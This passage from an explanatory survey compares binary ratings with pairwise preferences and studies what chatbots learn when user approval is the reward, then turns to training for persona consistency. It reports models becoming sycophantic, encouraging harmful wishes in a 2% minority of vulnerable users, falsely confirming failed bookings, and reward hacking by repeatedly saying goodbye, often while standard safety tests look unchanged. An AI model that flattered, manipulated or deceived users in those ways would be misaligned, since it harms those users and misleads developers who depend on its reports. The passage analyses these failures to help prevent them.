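| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Preferences without their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Scores, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |
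| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

Weighting by strength means multiplying the Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the winner was slightly better, better or much better. With this weighting, preferences and scores differed by only 0.3 points, or roughly nine tasks. Combining them added 0.7 points to the better of the two. For the last row, the researchers moved the model's parameters further in the direction the second stage had changed them. They tried nearly 30 distances, so the final 0.4 points may partly reflect a lucky choice.

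The training algorithm made much more difference to the dialogue model. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests judged by a language model, three versions of DPO trained on the preferences scored about 53, slightly below the starting model's 55.7. With the best reward model, PPO scored 58.6 and REINFORCE 85.0. REINFORCE's responses were also the longest, which can sway a judge, but it still scored 57.6 to PPO's 43.8 on a test that corrects for length.

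### Later comparisons

Wang and colleagues did not test binary ratings, but Jung and colleagues compared KTO and BCO with DPO on four newer models. On split pairs from two datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara, KTO generally did worse than DPO, and BCO did about as well. KTO's lead on UltraFeedback did not hold for these models, although KTO again used the same learning rate as DPO.

Jung and colleagues converted HelpSteer2's scores to binary ratings by counting only the top score as good, so both responses to a question could be bad. This is closer to real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than labeling one response in each pair good and the other bad. BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the two smaller ones.

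However, DPO had to use pairs derived from the scores. Wang and colleagues had found such pairs "comparatively lackluster" for training reward models, so DPO might have done better with preferences that annotators gave directly.

An earlier version of the BCO paper includes a harder test, in which each context had only one response and the good and bad responses tended to come from different kinds of task. KTO failed to improve a 1.6-billion-parameter model on two of three such datasets. Splitting preference pairs into binary examples would have hidden this problem, because every context would then have one good and one bad response.

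Computer code provides binary labels that don't depend on a rater, since a program either passes its tests or fails. Nechnech and colleagues used a pool of passing and failing programs for KTO and paired programs from the same pool for DPO. For one base model, the two methods differed by at most 1.2 points on each of seven benchmark scores, and KTO was ahead on five. Pairing seems to add almost nothing when the labels are reliable and absolute.

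Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, offer a mathematical reason why the formats can perform so similarly. They show that, with unlimited data, the DPO loss has the same gradient as a loss with two parts. One part raises or lowers each response separately, according to

$$s(y) = P(y \text{ beats a random other response}) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A response that wins 80% of its comparisons gets a signal of 0.3. The other part limits drift from the reference model and doesn't use the labels. A binary rating can replace $s(y)$ once the developer subtracts the average rating, as in REINFORCE.

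With limited data, DPO applies the second part only to the responses in its pairs, so probability can shift to responses that nobody has judged. For example, if training lowers the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser by 10 each, the loss doesn't change, although both responses are now about 22,000 times less likely.

Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, avoids this by treating all unlabelled responses as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. They report that PRO matched or beat DPO and methods designed for a single kind of feedback. It did about as well with one good example for every hundred bad ones as with equal numbers of each.

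Overall, the later results favour neither binary ratings nor pairs. With labels of similar quality, a good binary loss such as BCO or PRO does about as well as DPO, while KTO's results vary with the model, the data and probably the learning rate. But none of these studies collected both binary ratings and comparisons from the same chatbot users and trained on both, and most use language models as judges. Pairs from paid workers could still have a considerable advantage because of the selection bias and carelessness found in public ratings.

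### When to use which

Binary training is the obvious choice for a product that already collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because training on pairs would require the developer to generate the missing response in each pair. When Ma and colleagues trained models to imitate individual users' writing, their binary method outperformed CoPE, which generates a worse response to pair with each of the user's own texts and then trains with DPO. If thumbs-down ratings are concentrated in certain kinds of request, the developer should correct for that with a separate baseline for each context or the reweighting in the earlier BCO paper.

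Binary labels also suit properties that a response either has or lacks, such as passing a test or avoiding a specific fault. The code and repetition experiments support this, though the repetition experiment is also a reason to check that overall quality doesn't suffer.

Pairs are more useful when most responses are already acceptable and differ only subtly. In HelpSteer2, raters still preferred one response in nearly half of the pairs with equal scores, and a model could not have learned that preference from the scores. A developer who already has pairs can keep using DPO or try splitting them into separate good and bad responses for KTO or BCO. Splitting is especially worth trying if raters often contradict each other. Each method needs its own learning rate, because a comparison at the default rate may only show which method that rate suits.

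When paid annotators have to read two responses anyway, it makes sense to ask them to score each one, say which they prefer, and say how strongly. Wang and colleagues got their best reward model by combining all three. Developers can also use the scores to select examples for SFT by keeping every response above a fixed score, which they can't do with preferences alone.

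## What models learn when user approval is the target

A user's thumbs up records that a response pleased them when they read it. The response may still contain an error the user didn't notice, or praise a weak business plan. Training on such ratings makes pleasing responses more likely, even when they are inaccurate or against the user's interests.

A modest difference in approval can be enough. Suppose 80% of users would like a flattering assessment of their plan and 60% would like an honest one, and the reference model writes the flattering one 10% of the time. If the reward is the approval rate and $\beta$ is 0.1, the exact solution of the RLHF goal raises the odds of flattery by a factor of

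$$e^{(0.8-0.6)/0.1} = e^{2} \approx 7.4$$

and the model flatters 45% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, it does so 86% of the time. Filtering out careless raters wouldn't help, because everyone in this example rates sincerely.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give four reasons users may approve of a harmful response. People like to hear that they are right, they rate the response before its consequences appear, and they can't see everything the system did. A few may also want to encourage harmful behaviour. The best-known result of rewarding approval is sycophancy, flattering or agreeing with users instead of being honest with them.

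### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Fortune reports that when a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model told them they were "stepping into something very big". About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

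OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use feedback, more use of memory about the user, and fresher data. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In some cases memory also made sycophancy worse.

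It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a comparison with a version trained without the added reward. The ratings were also not new to its training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the episode, describes them as a regular part of how the company shapes its models' behaviour. In that post, OpenAI blames too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

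OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update. Such tests use thumbs ratings among other measures, so OpenAI was partly checking the model against the same kind of signal it had trained on. A model that earns thumbs up through flattery would do well in both training and the A/B test. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

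### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a release over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) stated that the company had changed how it used feedback, but did not describe the change. OpenAI said it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, and that it also looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits reflect more than a momentary reaction, but people may also come back to a chatbot because it flatters them.

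Pairwise preferences from users can cause the same problem. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* story, describes a "code red" that OpenAI's chief executive declared in December 2025 to make ChatGPT more popular. According to passages quoted by the blogger ziyunli, much of GPT-4o's popularity came from training on users' choices between two responses. ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day. Early versions trained heavily on them hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. OpenAI's engineers kept relying on these choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

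In its code-red memo, OpenAI called for "better use of user signals". Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* interprets this as pursuing engagement even if the models become more sycophantic, but it is unclear from the quoted words which signals OpenAI would use or how.

### Harm aimed at a small minority

Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the GPT-4o episode can't show what thumbs ratings do on their own. Williams and colleagues had tested this in 2024 with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already had safety training, and repeated the following cycle until the users' average satisfaction stopped rising:

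1. The model responds to users played by another language model.
2. The simulated users judge the responses, and the program labels the especially good and bad interactions thumbs up and thumbs down.
3. KTO trains the model on these labels.
4. The updated model starts a new set of conversations.

The researchers chose four situations in which they expected approval to reward harmful behaviour.

| Situation | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
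|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | No mention of the error | To claim success, or to discourage the booking |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

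Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and preliminary experiments with a different training method gave similar results.

In another test of the therapy chats, only a small share of users rewarded harmful responses. The background information described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the others appropriate advice. The result held when the model was not told that these users were gullible.

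An invented example shows why training favours this. Suppose susceptible users approve of 90% of harmful responses and 10% of appropriate ones, and these rates are reversed for everyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average approval rates are:

- Appropriate responses for everyone: $0.02 \times 0.1 + 0.98 \times 0.9 = 88.4\%$
- Harmful responses for everyone: $0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1 = 11.6\%$
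- Harmful responses only for susceptible users: $0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.9 = 90.0\%$

A model that can't tell the users apart gets the most approval by always responding appropriately. If it can tell them apart, targeting the minority raises approval by 1.6 points, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test.

Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. Even when all users rewarded harmful behaviour, training often didn't change the model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users did, the scores matched those of the original model. General tests contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful responses, so a developer would have to inspect conversations like those used in training to find them.

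### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first mixed examples from public safety datasets into the training data. These examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was solved.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations with harmful responses from the training data. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale. In a fourth version, they kept the harmful responses as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely confirming bookings, but the model learned instead to question whether the user should travel at all, which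 the filter was less likely to catch.

Even where the filter recognised harm well, as in therapy chats and political questions, the model could learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. Having the model write out its reasoning before responding was also an unreliable safeguard, because a model trained on therapy chats nearly always justified its harmful responses as good for the user.

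### What simulated users can show

The experiments show what training with KTO can produce when ratings reward harm, but not how often real people give such ratings. The researchers programmed the simulated users' reactions, and acknowledge that their scenario, in which trying something harmful leads to a good experience, is unrealistic. All the conversations came from situations chosen to reward bad behaviour, whereas a real product handles many ordinary requests and is usually trained on other rewards too.

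The booking task requires the fewest assumptions about users, because even a sensible user may give a thumbs up to a false confirmation if they can't see the tool's error. Williams and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues argue that users are easier to manipulate than annotators, because the model can get information about the user from the conversation but usually has none about the annotator.

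### Training for "love" reactions

Meta has tested approval as a reward with real users, and the side effects it reports are milder. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how the company used its predictor of "love" reactions as the reward. These are heart emojis that users can attach to responses, and about 0.1% of responses receive one. Meta chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using the chatbot. When the share of a new user's first-day responses with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, so they don't show that earning more hearts would make people stay.

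Meta first checked whether the predictor could forecast the results of live A/B tests. It used the predictor to score ten model versions' responses to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in love reactions in the tests. None of these versions had been trained specifically to increase love reactions.

The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted love. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and varied the weight on love. They compared the resulting versions in an A/B test, using at least a million prompts for each.

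| Weight on love | Increase in love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Both increases were statistically significant but small in absolute terms. Hearts per million responses rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, but its responses hardly changed in length.

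At the highest weight, helpfulness fell by 0.25 points. Meta describes this as a 16% drop, but a percentage means little for a Bradley-Terry score, which has no natural zero. If the scores are on the usual scale, annotators would prefer the original model's response about 56% of the time. That is a noticeable loss of helpfulness for 280 extra hearts per million responses.

The version with the highest weight also showed reward hacking, raising the reward in ways that don't serve its purpose. It sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often react when they are about to leave. Meta reports no visible hacking at the lower weight, but that version also said "bye" nearly three times as often as the original. Both versions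 asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original.

The predictor still forecast hearts fairly well after this training. Its average scores rose by 18% and 33%, both within the margins of error of the live increases. But an accurate forecast of hearts doesn't show whether the responses that earn them are useful. The predictor also gave low scores to some justified refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counter this. To address the repeated goodbyes, the researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score.

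### CharacterFlywheel and its user signals

For its chatbot characters, Meta gives approval a smaller role. CharacterFlywheel, the system described by Nie and colleagues, produced 15 versions of a Llama-based model between early 2024 and April 2025. The public could use the characters from July 2024. Each version went through roughly the same cycle:

1. Meta collects conversations with the current version, removes private or unsafe material, and limits how many come from any one character.
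2. Trained annotators choose the more engaging of two responses and rewrite poor ones. Some also tag responses that break the character's description.
3. Meta trains reward models on the annotators' choices and separate classifiers on users' reactions.
4. Several candidate responses compete for a place in the SFT data. After SFT come a small round of DPO and reinforcement learning.
5. Offline tests select a version for release, and a week-long A/B test compares it with the existing one.

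The A/B tests measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much active users used them (depth). Breadth rose by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%. Both measure engagement, so they don't show whether people benefited from the extra use.

In a small study, the classifiers for thumbs up and for continuing the conversation agreed well with the annotators' preferences. Meta still did not use them as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and Nie and colleagues give four reasons:

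- **Delayed feedback.** Users often ignore a useful clarifying question and give the thumbs up to the final answer. A model trained for thumbs up may therefore write a long answer when it should ask a question.
- **Ending bias.** Thumbs up tend to come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The researchers link this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
- **Different rates by activity.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can score well by recognising the activity instead of judging the response.
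- **Confounding context.** The classifier may rely on how satisfied the user already seemed before the response.

The activity and earlier messages distort a classifier's scores less when it ranks candidates for the same context, because all the candidates share them. A long or flattering candidate can still outrank a better one. Using the classifiers only to select SFT data limits how far training can exploit these faults but doesn't remove them.

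### What version 12 shows

Nie and colleagues also cite version 12's failure as a reason not to use the user-signal classifiers as a direct reward. In its A/B test, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Before release, a reward model trained on user conversations had scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of cases, while one trained on internal conversations had done so in only 43.7%. The researchers concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model.

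That reward model was trained on annotators' pairwise choices, not thumbs ratings. The paper mentions using user signals as additional rewards but doesn't say that version 12 was trained on them. Version 12's failure is therefore evidence against over-optimizing learned rewards in general, but provides little evidence about thumbs ratings.

Nie and colleagues recommend keeping the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%. They say later versions followed this rule, but their detailed results list 68.1% for version 14, one of the most successful. Version 14 also won 57.3% of comparisons on internal conversations. The gap between the two reward models' scores may be a better warning sign than a high score from one of them.

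Some unwanted habits can also grow without any reward. When Meta removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, the chatbot's emoji use still rose from an average of 0.2 to 0.48 per response over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A change in style after training on user feedback therefore does not prove that users rewarded it.

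### Rewarding longer conversations or happier users

A developer who uses behaviour instead of ratings has to decide which behaviour counts as approval. The chatbot company Chai Research openly chose engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to predict signs of interest, such as whether the user would reply, and used them to rerank candidate responses. This made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention by more than 30%. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

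Pang and colleagues examined how such targets affect the responses. They trained classifiers on 3.1 million BlenderBot responses and the users' next messages, then used each classifier to choose among 20 candidate responses. They had paid workers compare the chosen responses with the original model's, and used GPT-3.5 to check them for unwanted behaviour. The second column shows the percentage of comparisons that the chosen response won minus the percentage it lost.

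| Predicted reaction used for reranking | Lead over the original | Controversial responses | Unfriendly responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The reply has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The reply is positive and has at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| The reply is joyful and has at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

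Choosing responses that would keep the conversation going raised the share of controversial responses to 24.5%, possibly because people reply to provocation. Choosing responses that would bring joy halved the share to 8.5%. The percentages move in half-point steps, which suggests that each comes from 200 responses. If so, the rise could be due to chance, but the fall probably isn't.

Rewarding positive reactions also has drawbacks. Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's misfortunes. The joyful target didn't make the chatbot more sincere, since GPT-3.5 judged 22.5% of its responses insincere, compared with 20% for the original. Overall preference can hide such problems. Workers preferred the chatbot that targeted long replies by the widest margin, although its responses were more often unfriendly.

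### Why developers still use these signals

User feedback is cheap, comes from real use, and may represent a product's users better than paid annotators do. Frik and colleagues add that it lets a company monitor a system continuously, while audits are too slow and expensive for that. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and user feedback could help them do so. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI called thumbs ratings a useful signal, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

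Unpaired ratings can also train a competent reward model. Meta's researchers took a public set of pairwise preferences, kept one response from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A classifier trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than a reward model trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. As in the other experiments with split pairs, these labels were less noisy than real users' clicks.

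Predicting live reactions is useful even if the developer never trains on the predictions. Meta proposes using its love predictor to stop releases that would please users less, alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

A thumbs down can be helpful or harmful, depending on how the developer uses it. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, users tended to rate the chatbot negatively when it admitted that the booking had failed. Training on those ratings teaches the chatbot to hide the failure, but a developer who investigates them will find the broken booking tool.

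## Training a model to keep to its profile

A chatbot that plays a character can please its users and still get the character wrong. Its developer describes the character in a profile and wants responses that don't contradict that profile. Some developers have the stricter requirement that responses also reflect the profile, but a model can do this too much.

### Placing the profile in the context

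Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, paid workers to write 1,155 profiles of about five short sentences each. One profile describes an artist who has four children, recently got a cat, walks for exercise and loves *Game of Thrones*. The researchers then paired up other workers, gave each one a profile to act out, and asked them to get to know each other. The resulting dataset, Persona-Chat, has 162,064 messages, and much of the later research uses it.

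A model that trains on these conversations without the profiles learns to imitate a mixture of all the workers. When someone asks about pets, it may claim a cat in one message and deny having pets in the next. Profile conditioning adds the profile $p$ to the conversation so far, $c$, so that the model learns the distribution

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid p, c)$$

The training can still be ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If the profile describes an artist who recently got a cat, the artist's message about the cat is easier to predict with the profile as input, so lowering the loss teaches the model to use the profile. With current language models, the developer usually puts the profile before the conversation as text.

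Dialogue models in 2018 mostly used profiles by matching words. Zhang and colleagues' best model picked the real next message out of 20 candidates 34.9% of the time without a profile and 51.1% with one. They also had workers reword the profiles, so that "I like basketball" might become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". With the reworded profiles, the model scored 35.1%, hardly better than with none. Matching words is a poor way to keep a model consistent, because "I don't have a cat" shares most of its words with "I have a cat".

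Workers also held 100 conversations with each version of the models and scored them from 1 to 5. Giving the best model a profile raised its consistency score only from 3.36 to 3.44, which could easily be chance. Its engagement score fell from 3.88 to 3.50, probably a real drop. The profile still shaped the responses. When workers had to pick the model's profile from two options, they were right 81% of the time, compared with 59% for the version without a profile.

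### What an overall rating misses

Suppose the artist's conversation partner asks, "Do you have any pets?" The approval rates in this table are invented.

| Response | Relation to the profile | Users who approve |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, a cat." | Consistent | 50% |
| "I love animals. How about you?" | Neutral | 60% |
| "Only houseplants, but I've named all nine of them." | Contradicting | 80% |

A satisfaction classifier trained on such ratings would score the contradiction highest, so a reranker would send it. The users aren't at fault, because in Persona-Chat they never see the model's profile and can't know about the cat.

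Even if users dislike contradictions, the ratings may barely reflect it. Suppose one response in 20 contradicts the profile, and users approve of 65% of those and 70% of the rest. It would take about 7,600 ratings for this gap to reach twice its standard error. A classifier would also have to identify the contradictions, since the ratings don't mark them.

A developer can avoid this by showing reviewers the profile and asking a separate yes-or-no question about whether the response contradicts it. For the three responses above, the answers are no, no and yes, regardless of how appealing each response is.

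*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018) provides labels of this kind for sentences from Persona-Chat. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The dataset has 310,110 training pairs. Workers reduced each sentence to a simple relation, such as a person owning a cat, and the researchers derived the labels by comparing relations. This makes the labels only indirectly human judgements, and they can miss details that the relation leaves out.

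### Making contradictions unlikely

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, used these labels to choose good and bad examples. They trained a model with SFT on entailing and neutral sentences and applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of about 110,000 contradicting sentences.

The researchers tested the model by giving it two candidate responses and checking which one it assigned the higher average probability per word. The table shows how often this was the response that didn't contradict what came before.

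| Candidates | Ordinary training | With unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Entailing or contradicting, after one sentence | 72% | 96% |
| Neutral or contradicting, after one sentence | 18% | 78% |
| Neutral or contradicting, in a full conversation | 36.8% | 69.8% |

The ordinary model did much worse than guessing when the alternative was neutral. Li and colleagues attribute this to shared words. In one of their examples, a speaker mentions 12 years in real estate, and the ordinary model assigns a higher probability to the same sentence with "fifteen years" than to a correct restatement.

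Although training penalised every token of a contradiction, the model seems to have learned how a response relates to its context rather than simply to avoid certain words. Training made "I love running" far less likely after a speaker had said they did not like running, but more likely after a speaker had said they did. This is probably because the data contain similar sentences both as good examples and as bad ones. The model's predictions of ordinary conversation became only slightly worse.

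These tests used candidates from the same dataset as the training examples. Li and colleagues had human judges evaluate their methods for repetition and word choice, but not their method for contradictions. A later comparison by Adolphs and colleagues gives better evidence that the loss changes what a model writes, because it found that unlikelihood training reduced contradictions in generated responses.

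### Rewards of plus and minus one

Unlikelihood training treats neutral responses and responses that follow from the profile as equally good. Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to reward responses that reflect the profile. They matched the labelled sentences to their original Persona-Chat conversations and gave a response a reward $r$ of +1 if it followed from a line of the profile and −1 if it contradicted one. They dropped neutral responses, which would have had a reward of zero, leaving about 42,000 examples.

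The method is offline, which means that the model learns from existing responses and doesn't generate new ones during training. For each token $y_t$, the update is

$$r\,w_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is the REINFORCE update with an added weight $w_t$. The weight corrects for the fact that people wrote the responses, not the model. Ideally, it would be the token's probability under the model divided by its probability under whatever process produced the data. Nobody knows the second number, so Shea and Yu compared two assumptions:

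- **GOLD**, an existing method, assumes that all the examples were equally likely to appear in the data. The weight is then the model's own probability for the token.
- **VaRMI**, their own method, uses the same weight for contradictions but sets it to 1 for good responses. The model has already learned to imitate such responses, so the two probabilities should be close.

If the model gives a token in a good response a probability of 5%, GOLD multiplies the update by 0.05, while VaRMI applies it in full. GOLD therefore mainly reinforces tokens that were already likely. In responses that contradict the profile, both schemes make only very small updates to unlikely tokens, as unlikelihood training does.

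Shea and Yu criticise unlikelihood training for penalising contradictions token by token, which can make a model incoherent. But their own update also applies the same reward of −1 to every token of a contradiction, so the two methods differ less than their criticism suggests.

The 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 ranked 31 candidate responses in each of 542 conversations, before and after training with GOLD or VaRMI. Ten of the 31 contradicted the profile, so random choice would put a contradiction first 32% of the time. The original model did so 30.6% of the time, compared with 19.9% after training with GOLD and 20.3% after training with VaRMI. In a separate test set, GOLD made the good responses less likely, though by less than the contradictions, while VaRMI made the good responses more likely.

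For the human test, 90 people each chatted with one version of the chatbot for at least seven turns. They saw its profile only afterwards, then scored the conversation's quality and how well the chatbot had represented its profile.

| Version | Consistency (1–5) | Quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 3.67 | 3.20 |
| With GOLD | 4.30 | 2.77 |
| With VaRMI | 3.97 | 3.33 |

With only 30 people per version, GOLD's gain in consistency is the only statistically significant change from the original in these raw scores. VaRMI's gains became significant after adjusting for how strictly each person scores. But each person tested only one version, so the adjustment depends heavily on its assumptions.

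GOLD's lower quality score could also be due to chance, but the testers' comments support it. Several said the chatbot ignored what they had just said and talked about its profile, and some found the conversation almost scripted. For example, the artist might mention her four children when asked about the weather. The consistency question encouraged this because testers rated how well the chatbot represented its profile, not whether it had contradicted the profile. Shea and Yu suggest the best consistency score may be below the maximum, since few people reveal five facts about themselves in seven turns.

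They also point out an ethical problem. If a user asks the artist whether she is a chatbot, an honest answer almost certainly contradicts the profile, so it would get a bad consistency label. They told all their testers beforehand that the conversations would be with a chatbot.

### Using a classifier for consistency

Labels on existing sentences don't cover the new responses a model writes during training. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, used two classifiers to score these. One estimates how natural a response is, and the other checks it against each line of the profile. They illustrate the need for both with a natural-sounding response that contradicts the profile. The character drives a Honda Civic but says, "Well, I don't have a car. Bike instead lol."

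Their reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{natural}} + (1-\lambda)\big(\max_i E_i - \max_j C_j\big)$$

$E_i$ is the classifier's confidence that the response follows from line $i$ of the profile, and $C_j$ is its confidence that the response contradicts line $j$. If the artist mentions her cat but denies having children, the largest $E_i$ and the largest $C_j$ may both be 0.95. The consistency part is then zero, the same as for a neutral response, so the contradiction isn't penalized.

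A weighted sum also lets one quality make up for another. With equal weights, a response that sounds natural but contradicts the profile, with partial scores of 0.9 and −0.2, gets 0.35, while a clumsy but faithful response scoring 0.3 on both gets only 0.30. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that avoids this by taking the lowest partial score. The contradictory response would then get −0.2 and the faithful one 0.3. KuaiRP's partial scores measure format, length and variety, but the same rule would work for consistency.

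When Shea and Yu applied Song and colleagues' approach to BlenderBot 3, it ranked a contradiction first 31.2% of the time, slightly more often than the original model. More recent results are better. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, checked three automatic measures of consistency against human annotations, then used them as rewards. This reduced inconsistency by more than 55% in models playing a patient, a student and a chat partner. *Character-R1* (2026) rewards a model for looking up relevant facts about its character before it responds, and reports better results than earlier methods on most measures of the role-play test CharacterBench.

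Rewarding a model for other tasks can weaken its ability to stay in character. According to *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), training a model to give answers that a program can check may have this effect.

### Putting a quality score in the context

Saggar, Darling and colleagues (2025), in *Score Before You Speak*, use graded scores instead of good-or-bad labels. No person gives these scores, which come from a program:

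1. A language model replaces one noun at a time in the Persona-Chat responses, which nearly triples the number of training examples.
2. A program scores each altered response by how close its meaning is to the original's. The originals get 1.0.
3. SFT trains the dialogue model on all the responses, with each one's score in the context.
4. When the model is in use, the context always contains a score of 1.0, which asks for a response of the best kind.

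The model learns to produce bad examples only when the score is low, so it can learn from them without a loss that lowers their probability.

Four people rated responses to 100 test examples on a three-point scale, where 1 meant the response contradicted the profile, 2 meant it was neutral, and 3 meant it reflected the profile. The average rose from 2.58 with ordinary SFT to 2.86. Coherence and fluency also improved. But the averages don't show how many contradictions disappeared. A score of 2.58 could mean that 21% of responses contradicted the profile and the rest reflected it, or that 42% were neutral and none contradicted it.

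Adding the altered responses improved consistency only when training included their scores. On an automatic measure of consistency, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 57.9 after supervised fine-tuning on the original responses alone. Adding the altered responses without their scores lowered this to 43.2, while adding them with their scores raised it to 64.5.

The scores may not have needed to be graded. When Saggar and colleagues asked a smaller model for responses with a score of 0.95 instead of 1.0, its consistency fell from 66.6 to 54.2. Asking for 0.75 lowered it only to 51.1. The researchers attribute the sudden drop to the data, in which about a third of the examples have a score of exactly 1.0. The model had mostly learned to tell original responses from altered ones, which a good-or-bad label could also have taught it, but the researchers didn't test a version with only two scores.

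Similarity is also an imperfect measure of consistency. Changing one noun can make a response contradict the profile while leaving the rest of the sentence intact, and three quarters of the altered responses had similarity scores between 0.70 and 1.0. Other changes only produced a paraphrase.

### Violation tags in CharacterFlywheel

Meta collected a separate judgement on consistency for CharacterFlywheel, its system for improving chatbot characters. Annotators read a character's name, traits and instructions, then chatted with it and mildly challenged it to break from that description. They saw two responses at each turn and tagged any that violated the description. If both did, the annotator wrote one that fitted.

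Nie and colleagues report how often successive versions violated their instructions in such conversations.

| Version | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 26.6% | 22.6% | 17.9% | 22.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 5.8% |

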